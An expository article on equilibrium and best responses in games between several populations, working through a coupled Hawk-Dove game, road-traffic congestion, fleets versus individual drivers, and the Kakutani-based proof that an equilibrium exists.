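# Equilibrium and Best Response in Games Between Several Populations

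## What a game between several populations is

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which one party's result depends on what others do. Population games are the branch that deals with large groups of agents, such as drivers, firms or animals of one species. Each agent chooses among a few options, and the value of an option depends on how many agents in every group have chosen each one. The groups may differ in their options, in what they gain, or only in whom they meet. Examples include buyers and sellers, two species that share a waterhole, and commuters from different towns who use the same motorway. Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games*, list congestion, matching, competition between platforms and the adoption of new technology among the uses of such models. Theorists mostly use them to predict which ways of dividing the groups among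 their options could last.

### Strategies, payoffs and mixes

A strategy is a course of action that a player can choose, and a payoff is a number that measures how well the player does once everybody has chosen. In biology, the payoff usually represents reproductive success relative to some baseline, and in economics it usually represents a person's preferences (Sandholm, 2007, *Evolutionary Game Theory*).

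The biologist John Maynard Smith used a game named Hawk-Dove to explain why animals so often fight by ritual. Two animals contest a resource of value v. Each either escalates (Hawk) or merely displays (Dove). Two Doves split the resource and get v/2 each. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of v and leaves the Dove nothing. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning v or suffering an injury that costs c, and c is larger than v, so on average each gets (v − c)/2, which is a loss. Setting v = 2 and c = 3 gives these payoffs:

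| An agent who plays | against a Hawk gets | against a Dove gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1/2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Hawk does better than Dove against a Dove and worse against a Hawk, and an agent seldom knows in advance which it will face. The expected payoff averages the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If the opponent is a Hawk with probability y, Hawk's expected payoff is −0.5y + 2(1 − y), or 2 − 2.5y, and Dove's is 1 − y. The difference is 1 − 1.5y, so Hawk has the higher expected payoff when y is below two thirds, and Dove does when y is above it.

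A player may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each plain or "pure" strategy, such as 0.6 for Hawk and 0.4 for Dove. Against an opponent who is a Hawk with probability 0.4, Hawk earns 1 and Dove earns 0.6, so this mix earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 on average. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) gives the everyday examples of an inspector who audits at random and a poker player who sometimes bluffs.

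### Populations and states

Each agent in a game between several populations responds to how many agents choose each strategy, rather than to a single opponent. A population is a large group of agents who share one strategy set and one payoff function. The mass of population p, written m_p, is its size. Suppose that 3,000 drivers from town A and 1,000 from town B work in the same city. Counting in thousands, m_A = 3 and m_B = 1. Drivers from A choose between the motorway and a country road, and drivers from B choose between the motorway and a ferry.

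A population state, x^p, gives the mass of population p on each of its strategies. If half the drivers of each town take the motorway, x^A = (1.5, 1.5) and x^B = (0.5, 0.5). The social state x is the list of both population states. The support of a population state is the set of strategies with positive mass, so each town's support here contains two strategies. If every driver in town B took the motorway, x^B would be (1, 0) and the ferry would no longer be in the support.

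The game is a payoff function that gives, for each strategy i of each population p, the payoff F^p_i(x) at social state x. A population's average payoff is the sum of its strategies' payoffs, each weighted by the mass using that strategy, divided by the population's total mass m_p. Sun and Guo use the sum without dividing, which doesn't affect which strategy has the higher payoff because m_p is constant. Many authors set every mass to 1 and read the states as shares. *Multi-type random game dynamics* (2026) splits one large population into types, each with its own share of the whole and its own payoff function, so each type is equivalent to a population here.

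Sandholm (2009), in *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics*, lists five traits of the situations that population games fit. There are many agents. Each agent is small, so one agent's choice has little or no effect on anyone else's payoff. The number of roles is finite, meaning that each agent belongs to one of finitely many populations whose members have the same strategies and payoffs. Interaction is anonymous, meaning that payoffs depend on the distribution of other agents' choices, not on who chose what. Payoffs are continuous, so a slight change in the distribution changes them only slightly.

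Because each agent is small, it can compare strategies at the current state without working out how its own switch would change that state. One driver who leaves a motorway does not noticeably shorten the queue, but a haulage firm that took 500 lorries off it would. Anonymity excludes games in which it matters which individual an agent deals with. Continuity excludes sudden jumps in payoffs, such as when a bridge closes the moment the thousandth car arrives. The limit on roles distinguishes population games from an older literature on large games, where agents may be far more diverse. Sandholm (2015) makes this distinction in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, and adds that work on population games focuses far more on behaviour out of equilibrium.

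The mathematics also treats each population as a continuum of infinitely many agents, each of zero size. Real populations are finite, but Sandholm accepts the idealisation where individual choices hardly affect other agents' payoffs, or where individuals ignore such effects when they decide. The second condition might cover even the haulage firm, if its dispatcher ignores the firm's effect on the queue.

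### Two readings of a mix

When a population has mass 1, its state and a mixed strategy are both lists of non-negative numbers that sum to one. The list (0.6 Hawk, 0.4 Dove) can therefore describe a population in which every member randomises, playing Hawk with probability 0.6, or one in which 60% of members always play Hawk and 40% always play Dove.

If every member of a population plays Hawk with probability 0.6, or if 60% of members always play Hawk, a randomly chosen member plays Hawk with probability 0.6, so expected payoffs are the same. This is also true of intermediate cases, such as when half the members play Hawk with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.4. A biologist could tell these populations apart by following a few animals for a season, but not by counting Hawks on a single day. When members randomise, each must use the right probability, while in a divided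 population only the overall proportions have to be right, and no member needs to know them.

John Nash, whose notion of equilibrium underlies most of the theory, described games between several populations in his 1950 doctoral thesis, under the name "mass action". He supposed a separate population for each position in the game, with one participant drawn at random from each whenever the game is played. The participants need not understand the game, only gather experience of how well each pure strategy does. Since people in different positions do not collaborate, the probability of any combination of strategies is the product of their frequencies in the several populations, exactly as if each position held one player using a mixed strategy. Nash never published this interpretation elsewhere, and it was little known until shortly before the 1994 Nobel seminar, where the economist Jörgen Weibull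 quoted it at length. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) published the session as *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*.

Maynard Smith's idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy described a population whose members all use the same strategy, which may be mixed. Sandholm contrasts this with later dynamic models, in which different members play different pure strategies. In those models, and in population games generally, a mixed population state gives the proportion of members playing each pure strategy.

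### Effects within and between populations

In a game between several populations, an agent's payoff can depend on what members of its own population do, which is an own-population effect. It can also depend on what members of other populations do, which is a cross-population effect. Some games have only one of these effects.

Random matching between two populations has no own-population effects. Suppose each member of population 1 is paired at random with a member of population 2, as when buyers meet sellers, and both populations have mass 1. If the matrix U^1 holds population 1's payoffs, with its own strategies in the rows, then F^1(x) = U^1 x^2, so each strategy's payoff is an average over the strategies played in population 2 and does not depend on x^1. Population 2's payoffs likewise depend only on x^1. If half the buyers switched to hard bargaining overnight, the other buyers' payoffs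 would not change until the sellers reacted. Sandholm extends the construction to any number of populations, with one agent from each population in every match, and there are still no own-population effects.

Road traffic has both own-population and cross-population effects, because the delay on a stretch of road depends on the total mass of drivers using it, wherever they come from. In the example of the two towns, the motorway carries 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 thousand cars. Suppose the delay is 10 minutes plus 10 more for every thousand cars. Each driver then loses 30 minutes, a payoff of −30. Another 500 cars from either town would raise the delay to 35 minutes, so the two effects are equal per car on this road. The country road carries only drivers from A, so its delay shows only an own-population effect. In Sandholm's general formulation, a route's payoff is minus the sum of the delays on its links.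 On real roads, delay usually rises more steeply as the road fills, and payoffs in a congestion game are then no longer the simple weighted averages that random matching produces.

Mixed cases are also common outside traffic. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, give the examples of salmon fry, whose density in a stretch of water seems to depend on both older salmon and trout, and of traders who bargain partly with fellow villagers and partly with visitors. Leaving out one kind of contact can change the answer. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Populations with Conflicting Interactions* (2009) uses one payoff table for meetings within a population and another for meetings between populations, and the outcomes differ markedly when either kind of meeting is left out.

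### Hawk-Dove with two coupled populations

Benndorf and colleagues built a game in which the balance between the two effects is a single adjustable number. Two populations, each of mass 1, play Hawk-Dove with the payoffs in the table above. An agent meets a member of the agent's own population with probability w and a member of the other population with probability 1 − w. For the village trader, w is the share of deals struck with neighbours. (The original uses the letter κ for 1 − w, and payoffs of 0, 15, 3 and 9. Subtracting 3 from each and dividing by 6 gives −1/2, 2, 0 and 1, and a rescaling of this kind leaves every comparison between strategies as it was.)

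Write h1 and h2 for the shares of Hawks in the two populations, so that x^1 = (h1, 1 − h1) and x^2 = (h2, 1 − h2). The share of Hawks that an agent of population 1 faces is

y1 = w h1 + (1 − w) h2,

and for population 2 it is the mirror image, y2 = w h2 + (1 − w) h1. Hawk's advantage over Dove is 1 − 1.5 y1 in population 1 and 1 − 1.5 y2 in population 2. Written out, the first of these is 1 − 1.5w h1 − 1.5(1 − w) h2. The term in h1 is the own-population effect and the term in h2 the cross-population effect, and w shifts weight from one to the other.

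How much this matters shows at a single social state. Let 90% of population 1 and 30% of population 2 be Hawks, and vary w:

| w | y1 | Hawk's advantage in population 1 | y2 | Hawk's advantage in population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.35 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.75 | −0.125 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.35 |

At w = 1 the populations never meet. The first is crowded with Hawks, so its members would gain by switching to Dove, while members of the second would gain by switching to Hawk. At w = 0 agents meet only the other population, and the incentives reverse. The first population faces mostly Doves, so its members do better as Hawks. At w = 0.5 both populations face the same mixture and so have the same incentive, however much their own behaviour differs. Behaviour is the same in all four rows, but each population's best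 response, the strategy with the highest payoff at that state, depends on who meets whom. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, ran laboratory versions of the two extremes, w = 1 and w = 0, and Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the coupled design to every symmetric game with two strategies.

The game assumes that each agent picks a single strategy and uses it both within its own population and against the other. If agents could condition their choice on the opponent's population, each would have four strategies (such as Hawk against its own population and Dove against the other), and the game would split into two separate games. Benndorf and colleagues defend the assumption on several grounds. Membership may depend on something others cannot see, such as religious or political views. A firm cannot change its management structure or pay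 scheme each time it turns from a supplier to a rival. Agents with limited attention may also prefer to use one strategy for both cases, even when they could tell them apart.

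## How a population's best responses are defined

The social state fixes the payoff of every strategy, so a population's best responses are the strategies at the top of its payoff list. The pure best-response set of population p at social state x, written b^p(x), contains each strategy i for which

F^p_i(x) ≥ F^p_j(x) for every strategy j of population p.

The set always has at least one member, and it has several where strategies tie for the highest payoff.

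In the coupled Hawk-Dove game with w = 0.4, agents have 40% of their meetings inside their own population. If h1 and h2 are the shares of Hawks in the two populations, members of population 1 face a Hawk share of y1 = 0.4h1 + 0.6h2, and members of population 2 face y2 = 0.4h2 + 0.6h1. Hawk's payoff advantage over Dove is 1 − 1.5y, which is positive when y is below two thirds. Suppose 90% of population 1 and 40% of population 2 are Hawks, so the state is x = (0.9, 0.4). Members of population 1 then face a Hawk share of 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, and their payoff from Hawk is 0.10 higher than from Dove. Members of population 2 face 0.16 + 0.54 = 0.70, and their payoff from Hawk is 0.05 lower. So b^1(x) = {Hawk} and b^2(x) = {Dove}. Hawk is the best response in population 1, even though that population has more Hawks, because most of its members' meetings are with population 2.

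### The state that an agent responds to

b^p depends on the whole social state, including population p's own part. Suppose population 1 stays at 90% Hawks and the share of Hawks in population 2 falls from 40% to 20%. Members of population 2 now face a Hawk share of 0.08 + 0.54 = 0.62, so they do better as Hawks. Only their own population's behaviour changed, and this changed their best response. b^p does not depend on population p's own part if there are no own-population effects, as when buyers meet only sellers.

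An agent in a continuum does not respond to itself, because its own switch leaves x unchanged. In a finite population this is an approximation, usually a good one. If each population has 1,000 members, a Dove in population 1 who turns Hawk raises y1 by 0.0004 and so lowers Hawk's payoff by 0.001, which is small compared with an advantage of 0.10. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) gives a general bound for games in which payoffs depend on an aggregate of everybody's choices. If each of M agents does its best while treating the aggregate as fixed, none could gain more than a constant divided by M by taking its own influence into account.

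The best-response set b^p(x) contains the optimal choices for an agent who correctly believes that the state is x. It describes incentives but not what agents know. Sandholm splits the traditional assumption of equilibrium play into two parts, that agents hold correct beliefs about others' behaviour and that they choose optimally given those beliefs.

### Mixes and ties

The mixed best-response set B^p(x) contains every probability mix over population p's strategies that puts weight only on those in b^p(x). Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, defines the set equivalently for a single population as the mixes with the highest expected payoff.

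The two definitions agree because a mix's expected payoff is a weighted average of its strategies' payoffs. It can't exceed the highest of those payoffs, and it equals the highest only if all the weight is on strategies that attain it. If three strategies have payoffs of 5, 5 and 3, every split between the first two yields 5, and shifting a tenth of the probability to the third lowers the expected payoff by 0.2. A mix of two strategies is therefore a best response only if their payoffs are equal. Either one alone then does as well as the mix, so no agent has a positive reason to randomise, or to do so in any particular proportion.

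The probability mixes over n strategies form a simplex, which is a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. Its corners are the pure strategies, and each face consists of all the mixes of some group of corners. B^p(x) is the face whose corners are the strategies in b^p(x). With three strategies, the seven possible best-response sets are the three corners, the three edges and the whole triangle. A best-response set can never be "between 30% and 50% Hawks", because if Hawk and Dove tie, every mix of the two is a best response.

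### Jumps at a tie

Best responses can change abruptly even though payoffs change gradually with the state. If y1 rises from 0.66 to 0.67, Hawk's advantage in population 1 falls from 0.01 to −0.005, and the best response switches from all Hawk to all Dove. When y1 is exactly two thirds, B^1(x) is the whole segment between them.

Although best responses can jump as the state changes, B^p is upper hemicontinuous. This means that if a sequence of states x_1, x_2, … converges to x, y_n belongs to B^p(x_n) for each n, and the mixes y_n converge to y, then y belongs to B^p(x). To see why, note that if y puts positive weight on strategy i, then so does y_n for every large enough n, so i has the highest payoff at x_n. Payoffs are continuous, so i also has the highest payoff at x. This holds for every strategy with positive weight in y, so y is a best response at x.

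A strategy that is strictly worse at x stays strictly worse at states close to x. At (0.9, 0.4), population 1's best response remains Hawk for any change in the state that raises y1 by less than 1/15. New best responses can appear exactly at a tie and vanish as the state moves away from it. The even mix of Hawk and Dove is a best response at y1 = 2/3, but at y1 = 0.66 no best response is close to that mix.

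With a tie-breaking rule such as "play Hawk when tied", the best response would no longer be upper hemicontinuous. As y1 falls towards two thirds, the best response stays Dove, but at two thirds the rule would prescribe Hawk. Keeping the whole face at the tie avoids this. Sandholm uses upper hemicontinuity, together with the fact that a face contains every mix of its own members, to show that the best-response dynamic has a solution from every starting state. The standard proof that an equilibrium exists needs the same two facts.

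### Probabilities and masses

The mixed best-response set is defined in two ways. Sandholm's B^p(x) contains probability mixes, which sum to one, and he multiplies by the population's mass m_p when he needs a population state. For example, his condition for a Nash equilibrium is that x^p belongs to m_p B^p(x) for every p. *Dynamic population games* (Elokda, Censi and Bolognani, 2021) includes the mass in the definition. Its best responses are the population states z, with total mass m_p, that maximise z·F^p(x), the sum of each strategy's payoff times the mass assigned to it. Dividing this set by m_p gives Sandholm's, because multiplying every candidate's total payoff by m_p does not change their ranking. The two sets are the same when m_p = 1, as in Osawa's model.

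The drivers of town A illustrate the difference between writing a best response as a mix and as a population state. Of the 3,000 drivers, half use the motorway and half use the country road. The motorway takes 30 minutes. Suppose the country road takes 9 minutes plus 10 for every thousand cars, which is 24 minutes with 1,500 cars. The best response is then for all the drivers to use the country road, which is (0, 1) as a mix and (0, 3) as a population state in thousands.

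The best response (0, 3) gives the best choice for one driver while the others stay put, because z·F^p(x) uses the payoffs at the current state x, not those that would hold at z. It is not a plan for the town, since if all 3,000 drivers took the country road, it would take 39 minutes, while the motorway, with only the 500 cars from town B, would take 15. Replacing F^p(x) with the payoffs at z would give the problem of a planner who moves the whole town at once.

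### Several populations at once

A joint best response assigns a best response to every population. The set of all such assignments is the product B^1(x) × B^2(x) × …, which means that any member of one population's set may go with any member of another's. The reason is that F^p(x) is a fixed list of numbers once x is given, and the responses that agents elsewhere are about to choose do not enter it. Each set still depends on the behaviour of every population through x. In the Hawk-Dove game with w = 0.4, the joint set can be a point, an edge or the whole square of possible pairs of Hawk shares:

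| State (h1, h2) | y1 | y2 | B^1(x) | B^2(x) | Joint best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.70 | all Hawk | all Dove | one corner of the square |
| (1/2, 7/9) | 0.67 | 0.61 | every mix | all Hawk | one edge |
| (2/3, 2/3) | 0.67 | 0.67 | every mix | every mix | the whole square |

At (2/3, 2/3), Hawk and Dove both have a payoff of 1/3 in each population, so every mix is a best response for both. The set of joint best responses therefore includes the state in which everybody plays Hawk, even though Hawk's payoff there is −1/2 and Dove's is 0.

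### A planner in place of many agents

Now suppose that a single planner chooses for a whole population, as a guild might for the traders of one village. The planner wants the highest average payoff and counts the population's effect on itself. At w = 1, where agents meet only their own population, the average payoff at Hawk share h is

h(2 − 2.5h) + (1 − h)(1 − h) = 1 − 1.5h².

The term h² is the chance that a meeting is between two Hawks, and each of those fights lowers its participants' payoffs by an average of 1.5 each. The planner avoids these fights by choosing no Hawks, which gives an average payoff of 1. Individual agents don't all remain Doves, because a lone Hawk among Doves earns 2. Hawk and Dove are both best responses only when two thirds of the agents are Hawks, and the average payoff is then 1/3.

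At w = 0.4, the planner of population 1 has to take the other population's behaviour as given. When 40% of that population are Hawks, the average payoff in population 1 is 0.76 + 0.24h1 − 0.6h1², which peaks at 0.784 when h1 = 0.2. The individual best response at (0.9, 0.4) is Hawk, but if everybody in population 1 followed it, the average payoff would be 0.40. The planner chooses a mix even though, with 20% Hawks, a Hawk earns 1.2 and a Dove 0.68. A member who switched from Dove to Hawk would gain 0.52 but lower the combined payoff of the rest of population 1 by 0.52, so the planner has no reason to change the mix. The rule that a mixed best response requires equal payoffs therefore applies only to agents who take the state as given.

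When w = 0, population 1's average payoff is 1 − h2 + h1(1 − 1.5h2). This is linear in h1, so the planner prefers all Hawk or all Dove exactly when individual agents do. The difference between the planner's and individuals' preferences comes entirely from own-population effects. Random matching between populations has no such effects, so a whole population can be treated as one player with a mixed strategy, as in Nash's mass-action interpretation.

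The gap is large in road traffic. In *Wardrop Equilibria*, Correa and Stier-Moses (2010) trace the contrast to two principles of route choice that J. G. Wardrop stated in 1952. Under the first, which describes the result of individual best responses, all routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker. Under the second, drivers minimise total travel time. For example, suppose one road always takes an hour and another takes f hours when a fraction f of the traffic uses it. The second road is never slower for a single driver, so everybody uses it and the trip takes an hour. A planner would send half the traffic each way, for an average of 45 minutes. If the second road takes f^10 hours, the planner's average is about 17 minutes, and individual drivers still take an hour. Correa and Stier-Moses also report a theorem of Roughgarden and Tardos that, when delays rise in a straight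 line with traffic, individual choice makes total travel time at most a third longer than under the planner's arrangement. The first example reaches that limit, since 60 minutes is a third longer than 45.

### From large fleets to small agents

Most real traffic has a few large operators or many small ones, somewhere between one planner and a continuum. Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, gives a condition that covers the whole range. Let c_r be the delay on road r as a function of its total traffic x_r, and let x_r^k be the traffic that fleet k sends there. An individual driver compares delays c_r(x_r). A fleet that minimises its members' total travel time compares

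c_r(x_r) + x_r^k c_r′(x_r),

where c_r′ is the rate at which the delay rises with traffic. The extra term is the delay that one more vehicle causes to the rest of the fleet. A fleet at its best response uses only roads on which this sum is lowest.

Suppose K fleets, each with a mass of 1/K, share the traffic on the two roads of the first example. A fleet that sends a mass z to the second road, when total traffic there is f, compares f + z with 1. If every fleet sends the same mass, then f = Kz, and setting f + z equal to 1 gives f = K/(K + 1).

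| Number of equal fleets | Traffic on the second road | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a planner) | 50% | 45.0 |
| 2 | 67% | 46.7 |
| 9 | 90% | 54.6 |
| 99 | 99% | 59.4 |
| no fleets, only small agents | 100% | 60.0 |

As each fleet shrinks, so does the extra term, and the fleets' best responses approach those of individual drivers. Haurie and Marcotte established the general result in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983), a working paper that the journal *Networks* published in 1985. Each of their players serves one pair of origin and destination on a congested network and faces a demand function at the destination. The name Nash-Cournot refers to Cournot's model of competing firms, in which each firm allows for the effect of its own output on the market price. Haurie and Marcotte gave conditions under which such an equilibrium exists and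 is unique, and showed that in the limit its total traffic is that of a Wardrop equilibrium. Jacquot and Wan, in *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018), describe the limit as replacing each player with ever smaller players of equal size while the total traffic stays constant. The result gives a reason for holding the state fixed, because agents who allow for their own influence behave almost the same as agents who ignore it once they are small enough.

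What an agent responds to depends on the sense in which agents are small. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) compares two ways of making vehicles small when each takes a single route. If their number grows while their individual weights go to zero, the traffic in every Nash equilibrium approaches the Wardrop equilibria of the obvious limit game. If the vehicles keep their weight but each travels with a smaller and smaller probability, traffic stays random even in the limit and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of many rare independent events. The average traffic is then a Wardrop equilibrium of a different game, with adjusted costs. In this second case, a vehicle that does travel still adds its full weight to the traffic on its road, so its effect on the delay does not vanish, and it responds to a random amount of other traffic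 instead of a fixed one.

In *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information*, Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues (2026) study a coordinated fleet and a population of individual drivers, each of mass 1, that share a network. In their example, travel time is 4f + W on one road and 8f on the other, where f is the total traffic on the road and W is a random delay, equal to 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. At the only equilibrium, the individuals' choices equalise the expected times of the two roads, and the fleet sends two thirds of its vehicles down the first. The fleet's extra terms are then 4 × 2/3 and 8 × 1/3, which are equal, so each population is at its own kind of best response.

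Whether large fleets help everybody else depends on the network. Wan proves that on parallel roads with a common origin and destination, where delays rise with traffic either linearly or at an increasing rate, forming fleets reduces delays for both the fleets and the remaining individuals. The individuals gain most because the fleets make less use of the roads that individuals crowd onto. However, Correa and Stier-Moses report cases with just two origin-destination pairs in which large players do worse in total than small agents would.

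### Members with different tastes

A population has one payoff function, so its members all have the same best responses at a given state. If their preferences differ, the modeller splits them into several populations. Suppose that half of population 1 in the Hawk-Dove game heals slowly, and that an injury reduces their payoff by 4 instead of 3. Hawk's advantage for them is 1 − 2y1, so they prefer Dove when y1 exceeds one half. At (0.9, 0.4), where y1 = 0.60, Hawk's payoff is 0.20 lower than Dove's for the slow healers and 0.10 higher for the other half. The group should therefore divide evenly between Hawk and Dove, although no member is indifferent. The best-response set of an unsplit population could not describe this, because it includes an even division only when all members are indifferent.

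After the split there are three populations: hardy and frail members with a mass of 1/2 each, and population 2 with a mass of 1. The share of Hawks that population 1's members face still depends on the total of its two halves, and the joint best response is the product of the three populations' best-response sets. Elokda and colleagues define an agent's type to include every characteristic that affects its choice, and each type forms a population. Correa and Stier-Moses describe the traffic version, in which each type of vehicle has its own copy of the road network and delays depend on a weighted sum of the traffic on all the copies, so a lorry can count for more than a car.

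Agents with the same tastes but different information need similar treatment. In the example of Ambrogio and colleagues, each driver receives one of two messages about the random delay W. Among drivers whose message makes a delay more likely, 5/12 take the road at risk, compared with 11/12 of the others. The best-response condition holds separately for each group, with expected travel times based on that group's message.

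Splitting is exact when there are finitely many types, but not when tastes vary continuously, as they would if every driver valued a minute differently. Jacquot and Wan allow each agent in a continuum its own feasible choices and its own utility, which can include a dislike of departing from a preferred pattern of use. They show that the equilibria of games with finitely many players approach the equilibrium of the continuum as the players' feasible sets and utilities get closer to those of its agents, and they give explicit bounds on the remaining distance.

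## Equilibrium as mutual best response

A social state is a Nash equilibrium if no agent in any population would gain by switching strategy while everybody else stays put. Since B^p(x) is the set of population p's mixed best responses at x, the condition is that

x^p belongs to m_p B^p(x) for every population p.

At a Nash equilibrium, every strategy in use has the highest payoff available to its population. Sandholm (1997), in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets*, calls Nash equilibrium a necessary condition for stable behaviour among rational agents. If some agents could do better and knew it, they would switch strategies, and the state would change.

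In the coupled Hawk-Dove game with w = 0.4, the state (0.9, 0.4) fails the condition. Hawk is the best response in population 1 and Dove in population 2, so the 10% of population 1 who play Dove and the 40% of population 2 who play Hawk would gain by switching. At (2/3, 2/3), Hawk and Dove earn equal payoffs within each population, so nobody would gain by switching and the state is an equilibrium.

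### Where the condition came from

Nash's thesis contains two arguments for the condition. In one, rational players who know the whole game play it once and work out what to expect of each other. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation". The other is the mass-action reading, which Kuhn and colleagues reproduce. Nash assumed that each population uses each pure strategy with a stable average frequency. These frequencies determine the expected payoff of every strategy, and once participants have learned the payoffs, they use only the strategies with the highest payoff. Since the frequencies describe what participants do, only optimal strategies have positive frequency, which is the equilibrium condition. Nash did not show how the stable frequencies would come about.

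Traffic researchers independently reached nearly the same condition. Wardrop (1952), in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, stated the first principle of route choice, which describes drivers who each pick their own quickest route. If the travellers between each origin and destination form a population, and payoff is minus travel time, the principle differs from the Nash condition in only one way. Wardrop's wording requires unused routes to be slower, while the Nash condition also allows an unused route that is just as quick as the others. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) turned the idea into a mathematical model in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, which Yale published as a book in 1956. According to Boyce (2013), in *Beckmann's transportation network equilibrium model*, they built the model in 1952–54 on the Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which a maximum under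 constraints must satisfy and which were then very new.

In *Equilibrium Points of Nonatomic Games* (1973), David Schmeidler set out a general theory of games with a continuum of players, which neither Nash nor Wardrop had done. Each player may have a different payoff function. Schmeidler proved that an equilibrium exists, and that if payoffs depend only on a player's own choice and the average of everybody's choices, there is an equilibrium in which almost every player uses a pure strategy. Andreu Mas-Colell simplified the theory in *On a Theorem of Schmeidler* (1984) by leaving out the players' identities. Here a game is a distribution of payoff functions, and an equilibrium is a joint distribution of payoff functions and actions in which almost everybody's action is optimal given the overall distribution of actions. With finitely many payoff functions, such a joint distribution gives the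 mass of each group that plays each action, which is a social state. Sandholm's population games have this form, with any continuous payoff function F.

Mutual best response can be a very weak condition when the population is a continuum. Suppose that each agent picks 0 or 1 and that everybody's payoff is the average of all the choices. In a population of 1,000, an agent who switches from 0 to 1 raises the average, and therefore their own payoff, by 0.001, so the only equilibrium is for everybody to pick 1. In a continuum, no single agent can change the average, so every state is an equilibrium.

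### Why an equilibrium always exists

Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium. The standard proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem. Let K be a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in ordinary n-dimensional space, where convex means that K contains the line segment between any two of its points. Suppose that a rule φ assigns to each x in K a non-empty, closed and convex subset φ(x) of K, and that φ is upper hemicontinuous. Then some x in K belongs to φ(x).

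Kakutani's theorem is applied to a population game with K as the set X of all social states and φ(x) as the set of joint best responses, m_1 B^1(x) × m_2 B^2(x) × …. The proof consists of checking that K and φ satisfy each of the theorem's assumptions.

1. The possible states of population p form a simplex scaled up to mass m_p, which is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. X is the product of these simplices, so it has the same properties.
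2. φ(x) is a non-empty subset of X. Each population has finitely many strategies, so at least one has the highest payoff, and any mix of the best ones becomes a possible population state when multiplied by m_p.
3. φ(x) is convex and closed, because each B^p(x) is a whole face of a simplex and a product of such faces is convex and closed.
4. φ is upper hemicontinuous, because each B^p is.

Kakutani's theorem then yields a state x that belongs to φ(x), so x^p belongs to m_p B^p(x) for every p, and x is an equilibrium. Nash (1950) used the same argument in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* to prove that ordinary games have equilibria. Elokda and colleagues follow the same steps in a more complicated setting.

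The convexity in step 3 doesn't require payoffs to be linear in the state, because each best-response set uses the payoffs at a fixed x. By contrast, a planner choosing for a whole population might do equally well with everybody on one strategy or everybody on another, and worse with any mixture. The planner's best choices would then be two separate points, and Kakutani's theorem would not apply.

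Hawk-Dove in a single population illustrates the theorem. The best-response share of Hawks is 1 when the current share h is below 2/3 and 0 when it is above. At h = 2/3 the two strategies do equally well, so every share from 0 to 1 is a best response, and the graph of best responses against h contains a vertical segment. An equilibrium is a point where the graph meets the diagonal, which happens on this segment. If agents always played Hawk when tied, the graph would contain only the top point of the segment and would not meet the diagonal.

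Jumps in payoffs can also remove every equilibrium. Suppose a bridge is quicker than a ferry while fewer than half the drivers use the bridge, but the bridge closes as soon as half do. If fewer than half use the bridge, ferry users would gain by switching. If half or more use it, bridge users would gain by taking the ferry.

### An inequality and a picture

An equivalent form of the condition turns many comparisons into one inequality. At an equilibrium, population p's state x^p gives the highest total payoff, at current payoffs, of all the ways of dividing its mass. So (y^p − x^p)·F^p(x) is at most 0 for every possible state y^p of that population. Adding these up over the populations gives

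(y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every social state y.

The converse also holds. If the inequality is true for every y, it is true for every y that differs from x only in population p. The other populations' terms are then zero, which leaves the condition for p alone.

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a variational inequality. The difference y − x describes a reallocation of agents, and (y − x)·F(x) is what the movers would gain in total if payoffs stayed at their current values. At (0.9, 0.4) in the Hawk-Dove game, moving population 1's Doves to Hawk contributes 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01, and moving population 2's Hawks to Dove contributes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The total is positive, so the state is not an equilibrium. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (Avramopoulos, 2014) compares this inequality with a stricter one, named after George Minty, which uses the payoffs at y instead of x and requires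 (x − y)·F(y) ≥ 0 for every y. Its solutions are always Nash equilibria, but many Nash equilibria do not satisfy it.

The variational inequality also has a geometric form. From a state x, the possible directions of movement are those that keep every population's mass constant and do not make any strategy's mass negative. The normal cone of X at x is the set of vectors whose inner product with each of these directions is zero or less, so every nonzero vector in it makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with each direction. Sandholm can therefore restate the inequality as the theorem that x is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the payoff vector F(x) lies in the normal cone of X at x.

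For two populations of mass 1 with two strategies each, the state space is a square. In Hawk-Dove, the horizontal axis is h1, the share of Hawks in population 1, and the vertical axis is h2, the share in population 2. Each state has an arrow whose horizontal part is Hawk's payoff advantage over Dove in population 1 and whose vertical part is the same advantage in population 2. The arrow points right if members of population 1 would gain by switching from Dove to Hawk, and up if members of population 2 would.

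A state inside the square can move in any direction, so it is an equilibrium only if its arrow has zero length. On an edge, away from the corners, the arrow must have zero length or point straight out of the square. At a corner, it may point anywhere in the quarter-circle between the two outward directions.

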